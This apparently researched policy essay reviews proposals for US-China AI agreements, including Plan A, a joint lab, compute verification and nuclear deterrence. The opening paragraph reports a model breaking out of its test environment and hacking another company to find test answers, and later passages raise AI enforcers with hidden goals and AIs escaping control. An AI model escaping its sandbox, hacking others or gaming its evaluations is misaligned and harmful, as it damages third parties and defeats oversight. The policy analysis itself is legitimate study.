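However, the rival has to trust the device. The rival's inspectors would have to establish what the system would do in a situation that has never happened, and that its builder can't switch it off or replace it. Forethought accepts that this could be difficult. AI companies can't currently give that assurance even about their own systems. For example, an OpenAI model exploited unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, looking for the answers to its test, according to an interview summarised in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

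The two states could also build an enforcer together. Forethought describes an impartial military, strong enough to deter either state and controlled by AI systems bound to the terms of the agreement. A human world police force has never been feasible, because there would be too much to gain from capturing it. If both states designed the AI systems, they might in principle be able to make them tamper-proof and check their motives. That depends on the same unsolved problem as before, but with more at stake, because nobody could overrule the enforcer if it turned out to have other goals.

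The enforcer would also have to keep growing. A force that could deter states with 10 units each could not deter a state with 5,000, so the agreement would have to give the enforcer a share of the growth. The states would have to build it before either of them got a decisive lead, since a state with such a lead would have no reason to allow it.

A less dramatic option is to merge some of the two states' functions, so that each depends on the other. The members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them less likely. Britain's departure in 2020 showed that a member can still leave if it accepts the consequences. European integration also took half a century, and the rivals in an AI race may not have that long.

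### One laboratory for two countries

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries merge their AI research. They think disarmament suits AI badly, because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI loses the medicine and economic growth along with the weapons. But AI is easy to share. One country can use a model without making it less useful to another, so the leader can help its rival catch up by sending it a copy.

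But the leader could send an inferior copy and keep the best model for itself. A joint laboratory is supposed to remove that suspicion, because both countries know they have the best AI as long as the laboratory is the best in the world.

Goldstein and Salib imagine merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay in the field, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. OpenSeek would train one model and adapt it for each country. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running AI, because having the best model is of little use to a country whose rival can run 10,000 times as many copies.

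A joint venture is an attractive way to enforce a deal because the two sides share continuously, and if it breaks up, both leave with the same knowledge. A laggard would lose very little by joining, but the leader would lose its lead and couldn't regain it by leaving.

The main weakness of a joint laboratory is that it has to stay the best. A secret national programme could start with everything the joint laboratory knew, add one improvement of its own, and be ahead at once. The researchers would know exactly what to improve. Sharing a building wouldn't reveal such a programme, so the two states would still need to inspect each other's data centres, both to detect one and to enforce the equal split of computing power. Even with identical basic models, they could end up with different weapons, since each state could adapt its version for military use in private.

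Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful about safety than two rivals would be. It probably could be if it had no competitors. But if it must outperform every other project in the world, it can slow down only as much as it can without falling behind them.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an enforceable agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. An earlier scenario from the group, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

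As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, Plan A has four principles. The two states first slow development by banning rapid intelligence explosions. Companies publish the methods they use in their research data centres but keep their dealings with customers private. Firms in many countries then catch up with the leaders, so no project has an overwhelming lead. The last principle, that progress should be reversible, provides the enforcement. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the computing capacity they have built since it began.

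Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains how the slowdown would work. Both countries limit how capable AI may be and raise the limit at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and put those AIs to work on making more advanced ones safe. Because even this slow path would bring enormous growth, the countries also have to keep their economies in balance. If the two economies started out equal and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The scenario therefore confines AI-driven growth to monitored zones and lets countries double their output at most once a year.

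Plan A is mostly a pause combined with shared access to technology. Countries that join later receive data centres, AI services and part of the new wealth in exchange for following the rules. The two leaders try to stay evenly matched, so that neither could take the other's share, rather than starting by agreeing what fraction of the distant future each will own.

Each side would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without a war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. The chips in them would also stop working without regular permission from the rival. The idea is that a state that cheated would lose the computing power it had gained under the agreement and be back where it started.

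The scenario puts the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens, and defends the plan only as better than the alternatives. According to Lawfare, he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, so the range is provisional.

### Finding the chips and checking their work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether each state can tell what the other is doing. Inspectors have to find the chips and then work out what those chips are computing.

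AI chips look easier to find than missiles or centrifuges. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Many of the chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records can help inspectors trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could together locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten.

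A secret project would still be possible. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and did it well, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage of the plan that a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so little computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and it puts the chance of such a project winning at less than 10%. The group favours the plan, and its estimates assume that the United States carries the plan out competently. It also says that its members had different intuitions and that much uncertainty remains.

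Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of winning. If it doesn't win, it either comes to light and restarts an even race, or achieves nothing. A state with logarithmic utility should not start the project if the chance of discovery is more than about 2%. With square-root utility, the threshold is about 15%. A state with linear utility would go ahead whatever the chance of discovery.

One reader of the plan objected that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. That slowdown gives a country that is behind a good reason to sign, but not to cheat afterwards, since the race it had been losing would resume if the cheating were discovered.

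The second job is much harder, because how much computing a data centre does won't show whether it is running a permitted model or training a forbidden one. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes a way to check without exposing trade secrets.

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic between its computers.
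2. The owner keeps the recordings, but the inspectors get a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, so the owner can't alter it later without their noticing.
3. The inspectors choose some recordings at random.
4. A sealed computing facility repeats the calculations to see whether they match what the owner declared, and releases only the answer that both sides agreed it could release.

Choosing which calculations to check at random favours the inspectors. If they check one in a thousand, a cheater who hides 100 calculations has about a 10% chance of being caught. One who hides 5,000 has a 99% chance, and a serious AI project needs a great many calculations. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to stay in the agreement while breaking it has to avoid being caught every time. However, the cheater can practise beforehand on a copy of the equipment.

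False alarms are a more awkward problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of calculations a day. Even if only one honest calculation in a million failed the check, inspectors would face alarms every day. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all as faults could let cheating go undetected. Cankaya wants the two sides to settle in advance how an investigation would proceed, from a first query to a finding of error or malice.

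Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says it is not yet known whether the devices can split a signal without weakening it too much, or whether factories could make enough of them. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design, and according to Astral Codex Ten the technology could be ready in one to two years. The initial hardware might cost a few billion dollars, which is little compared with the cost of the data centres. Amodo, a firm that builds such tools, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some tools can check only one kind of claim, so engineers need governments to tell them which claims matter most.

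Even a perfect count of the chips would become less useful as algorithms improve, because a dangerous AI might eventually run on the sort of hardware a university owns. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. Counting chips could probably support an agreement for only a decade or two.

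### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A lets computing power grow while restraining the software. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with firewood. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the agreement would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Researchers would also have published the forbidden algorithms by then, so a cheater could use them immediately.

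The threat of destruction therefore works only if the other side can notice the breach, reach the data centres and destroy them within days or hours, before the cheater copies its new AI to a safer place.

Each side would also have to be willing to punish cheating. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other could stop them from enforcing Plan A. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. To prevent quick rebuilding, they would need to destroy each other's chip factories and robots too, which by the 2030s might make up most of the physical economy.

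China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's computing power by 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps older chips in storage, in the same proportions as before the agreement, so the American stockpile is ten times the size of China's. If each side's chance of winning a renewed race matched its share of the two countries' computing power, the destruction would cut China's chance from about 36% to 9%. China would pull the switch only if it feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion more than losing the race, and a later government might fear losing more.

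Forethought suggests letting AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm would be disastrous. Its other suggestion looks better. The two states could freeze the amount of hardware and let the software improve slowly, which would leave much less hardware to fuel a sudden advance if the agreement failed. They could still permit more hardware later, whereas a state that had already built it would be reluctant to give it up. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models with readable reasoning may be easier to keep safe than smaller, more efficient ones. One contributor to Plan A also prefers to restrict hardware, and thinks this might by itself gain fifteen to thirty years in many cases.

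Another objection is that Plan A offers almost no intermediate steps between an argument and the destruction of two economies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. But states usually sign agreements to get something more predictable than this, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. Experts might also disagree about whether AI progress is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. And either state could use its power over the other's data centres to win an unrelated dispute. A member of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still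 thought the loose version far safer than a race.

The plan would also change who is ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is least likely to accept the terms that would attract China, which are access to algorithms and time to catch up. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can't settle that dispute, however good they are. A cautious country in the lead should refuse an equal split only if it is nearly sure of winning, so an American refusal would suggest that Washington is very confident or that it dislikes Chinese gains in themselves.

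### What has to come first

Some of these mechanisms have to exist before anyone signs. The two states need a reliable count of each other's chips, because a state that expects an agreement can use the delay to hide some. One author of Plan A thinks secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began deep into an intelligence explosion. The states also need to agree on steps they would take after a suspicious reading before resorting to a bombing raid, which would require good diplomats but no new technology. And each must keep enough capacity to resume the race. Otherwise, one of them would be in the position the Soviet Union would have faced under the Baruch Plan, open to inspection and without a bomb.

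Whether the two sides need to check individual calculations from the first day depends on what they limit. They can verify a cap on the number of chips by counting them, but a ban on certain kinds of research, like Plan A's, requires equipment that nobody has demonstrated. This is another argument for starting with a cap on chips, which would slow the race while engineers finished the equipment. However, a state could still attempt an intelligence explosion on the chips it was allowed to keep.

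Some of the preparation needs no agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that slowing American companies would slow China too. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures.

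AI systems that bind their own builders, and a joint force to police the agreement, could come later, but they must be in place before either state could defeat the other and the enforcer together. Until then, little except the balance of power would hold either state to its promise of 5,000 units, and the first agreement would mainly give the two states time to build something stronger. If they couldn't do that, they would have to keep extending the slowdown or go back to racing, with much better algorithms than they had when they stopped.

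## Do the United States and China behave as the argument expects?

The case for a sharing agreement assumes that both governments expect the race to have a single winner. A government that doesn't expect one has less reason to race for a decisive strategic advantage or to insure itself against a rival's victory.

American leaders often talk as though they expect AI to give one country a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to lead. But the slogan is weak evidence of what he expects, because it could just as well be about which country's companies make the most money.

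### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

People who expect a decisive advantage have to explain how it would overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and others have raised two main possibilities. Superintelligence might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leading country could destroy them all at once, or design a missile defence that stops every missile.

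Fearon, whose account of war underlies much of the argument for sharing, thinks neither is likely. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak country can deter a strong one. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

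To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same moment. Fearon points out that this would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. For example, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to work, would have only a 37% chance of complete success. Better AI could make each step more reliable, but the attacker couldn't measure that reliability under realistic conditions. The defender could also add decoys.

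A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. A threatened state could hide weapons on the seabed, or smuggle small ones into its rival's territory, much as Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon also reports Andrew Lim's suggestion that if AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships can't follow.

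Some of these measures would be dangerous, and Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new risks as well as costs. He also allows that AI might help a state seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, or cripple a rival's military communications for a time. He has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the biggest problems.

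The disagreement is largely about how to reason about a technology nobody has seen. Fearon thinks we can't have a useful discussion of policy if we imagine any power that physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's case is strong for AI that improves on today's weapons, but weaker if AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade, because the attacker might then have methods that today's defenders can't plan for. Even then, the attacker would have to build the new weapons and train people or machines to use them, which would give its rival some time to respond.

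Spying could also prevent a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), among other works, for the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote both papers, so the citation isn't an independent endorsement. A leader whose rival steals each new model within weeks would have only those weeks to turn its lead into a military victory.

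The United States and China may not be competing for a single prize. In *The Real AI Race* (2025), an essay cited by the editors of the RAND collection, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre describe five separate AI races between the two countries. If each country won some of them, the result could be a lasting balance of power.

### How doubt changes the bargain

These objections affect the case for sharing differently. Fearon's argument implies that the loser would keep its territory, but not that it would get a share of the new wealth. In Forethought's model, the surplus from a deal is almost as large when the loser would otherwise miss out on the growth as when it would otherwise be ruined.

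Deterrence could also help enforce the deal. Even a small risk of ruin should make a cautious winner keep its promise to share, and a loser that still had its nuclear weapons might create such a risk. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the side with the stronger army. But a state would accept a high risk to save its capital and probably a much lower one to collect its share of asteroids. A promise to respect the loser's sovereignty would therefore be easier to enforce than a promise to share wealth.

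Espionage and a two-power balance make it less likely that there will be a winner. The table shows how this affects two evenly matched states with logarithmic utility, assuming that if nobody wins outright, each ends up with 5,000 units however fast it developed AI. The last column shows how much risk of a shared catastrophe would deter a state from racing while its rival held back, if doing so gave it a 70% chance of being the winner and a catastrophe left both states with 1 unit.

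| Chance of a single winner | Each side demands | Surplus from a deal | Risk of catastrophe that deters racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 9,800 | 29% |
| 50% | 707 | 8,586 | 12% |
| 10% | 3,381 | 3,238 | 2% |
| 1% | 4,808 | 384 | 0.2% |
| None | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

Doubt weakens both motives, but it weakens the motive to race faster. A government that sees a 10% chance of a single winner still has a good reason to want insurance, worth about a third of the total to the two sides together. But it should not accept even a 3% risk of catastrophe to improve its odds of being that winner. (It might still develop AI quickly for other reasons, such as profit.)

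But Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that fears a disarming strike could attack first even if such a strike is impossible.

The two governments may also disagree about how likely a single winner is, which can make a sharing agreement harder to reach. Suppose China sees only a 1% chance of a single winner, while the United States is sure there will be one and 95% sure it will be the United States. China demands about 4,800 of the 10,000 units available, because it expects to get nearly half anyway. The United States demands about 6,300. Together they want more than the total, so they can't agree, even though both are cautious.

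### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They also cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's observation that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if their government thinks it is in a race. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

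This is useful evidence about public behaviour, but a secret programme would leave few public signs. Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb, for example, was secret. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials who support talks with China argue the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That benefit would be small if Washington already understood them well.

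The contrary evidence is also thin. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. In November 2026, Trump said that he and President Xi had discussed the subject and were both very interested in it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But they did not discuss a definition, and Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so he could have meant an interest in AI of any kind.

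China competes in AI, but it could want better models for its factories, army and exports without seeking a decisive advantage. The public evidence fits this more limited aim better than it fits a race for superintelligence, though it can't rule out a hidden project or a later change of mind.

American beliefs about China could cause the race. Even when both sides would prefer mutual restraint, each should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If companies persuade Washington that China is probably racing, Washington should race, and China would then have a reason to race too. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

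The United States hasn't raced consistently either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to keep a decisive lead would presumably not let its rival buy the hardware to catch up. But BigGo Finance reports that Washington tightened the restrictions again just before the two countries' leaders met in November 2026.

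These controls matter because computing power affects each side's odds of winning. If each side's chance equaled its share of computing power, the ten-to-one American lead in the AI Futures Project's scenario would give the United States about a 91% chance. With logarithmic utility, the United States would then demand about 4,300 units to forgo racing, so it would only just prefer an equal split, while China would accept less than 3 units. These odds are a rough guide at best, because the ten-to-one ratio comes from a scenario and a laggard that stole the leader's models or found better algorithms would have a better chance than its share of computing power.

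### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, Chow reports. They held the first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry.

The decision to start AI talks within the trade negotiations may suggest that the United States and China don't each expect the other's AI to disarm them. If they did, they would probably want their defence officials to lead the talks. But the trade negotiations were already running and had produced results, so they may have been the most convenient place to start.

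Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese account in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both and shows that their passages on AI are almost identical, each describing two commitments.

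- **A dialogue.** The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology.
- **An incident channel.** They will set up a line of communication between the two governments for AI incidents.

The wording differs in two small ways. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026 and China expected it "in" November, and the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where China wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese text. So the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI of every kind, and its name is not evidence that either government expects AI far beyond human ability.

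Neither passage divides future resources or power, and neither does anything else on China's list. The opening item comes closest to a promise of sovereignty. Both sides agree to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, but that is far too vague to bind the winner of an AI race. AI is seventh of the eight items on Xinhua's list.

The incident channel is meant for dangers that both countries share. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked computers in the other country, a quick call might stop that country from treating the attack as an act of war. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its AI was.

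The same summit shows that the two countries can divide familiar kinds of gains. They agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Each side could judge what it was giving up, deliver it soon and withdraw it if the other cheated. However, the deal covered only what the White House called "non-sensitive goods".

### The Shenzhen talks

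By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two countries had launched their new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik International's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reports that the two agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

In public, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They had differed in a similar way in September, when *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* contrasted Xi's measured tone with Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

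If those statements reflect what the two leaders believe, the United States is less worried than China, and China would have to offer more to get it to hold back than it would have to offer a rival that shared its fears. But each leader has reasons to talk this way whatever he believes. A country that is behind benefits from rules that slow the country ahead, and the country ahead can hold out for better terms if it seems unworried.

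The most specific result concerned the military use of AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) describes this understanding as separate from the competition between the two countries.

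A state could keep a promise to have a human approve each attack and still win a decisive advantage, since its AI could design the weapons and plan the campaign. The promise lowers the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it doesn't slow AI development or give the losing state anything.

It would also be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that inspectors would need access to both countries' military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Inspectors might then be able to tell which systems are military, but not whether a person had made a particular decision or merely approved the machine's recommendation.

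*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. None of the accounts of Shenzhen describes a term that divides future wealth or power, guarantees the loser's sovereignty or gives both countries access to the leader's models.

This silence has several possible explanations. The governments may not expect a decisive winner, and so see little need to insure against losing. They may expect one but think that no promise to share would be kept after one side won. The United States may be too confident to offer anything China would want. Or no senior official may have considered the idea. Any of these would produce the same silence, so we can't infer from the talks whether either government would reject a sharing agreement that it thought would hold.

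The United States and China are willing to discuss AI while competing over it. Dialogue could be a first step towards counting chips or setting limits, but the United States and the Soviet Union talked for years about atomic energy without agreeing to control it.

### What players do when they act out the race

No state has yet had to choose between sharing superintelligence and racing for it, so some researchers have asked people to act out the choice. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

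In the standard design, two teams play states and two play technology companies. All four try to develop "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level in the game.

1. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything it can think of, and decides how to spend its research effort.
2. It can keep either choice secret from the others.
3. All the teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's.
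4. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses. The game therefore combines a contest for a prize with a shared danger, as many of the mathematical models do. Unlike those models, it lets the players invent their own agreements.

Cooperation was difficult in the games, and usually came only when a government nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but neglected it in private. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

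In the games, the teams usually split into national blocs, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of models or secret algorithms was one of the most common events. Teams also often reached the most advanced level at the same time, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all". We would expect such ties if espionage makes leads short-lived. But the game divides progress into levels and time into turns, which makes ties more likely than continuous progress would.

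The finding closest to the argument for sharing is that the facilitators came to think the best outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy and values of states with opposing ideologies. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They add that such agreements are hard to design and that researchers have neglected them.

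These findings are the impressions of three people who helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators could push the story in particular directions, deliberately or unintentionally. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The findings use words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts, so we can't tell whether agreements held in five games or twenty.

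The players weren't typical of governments either. Most groups had eight to twelve people, many of whom were working in AI or training to. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, although eight were online. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. People like this may be more willing to cooperate than a real cabinet, yet they still found it very hard. On the other hand, a player who breaks a promise in a game loses only the goodwill of the other players, so the games may exaggerate how often states would lie.
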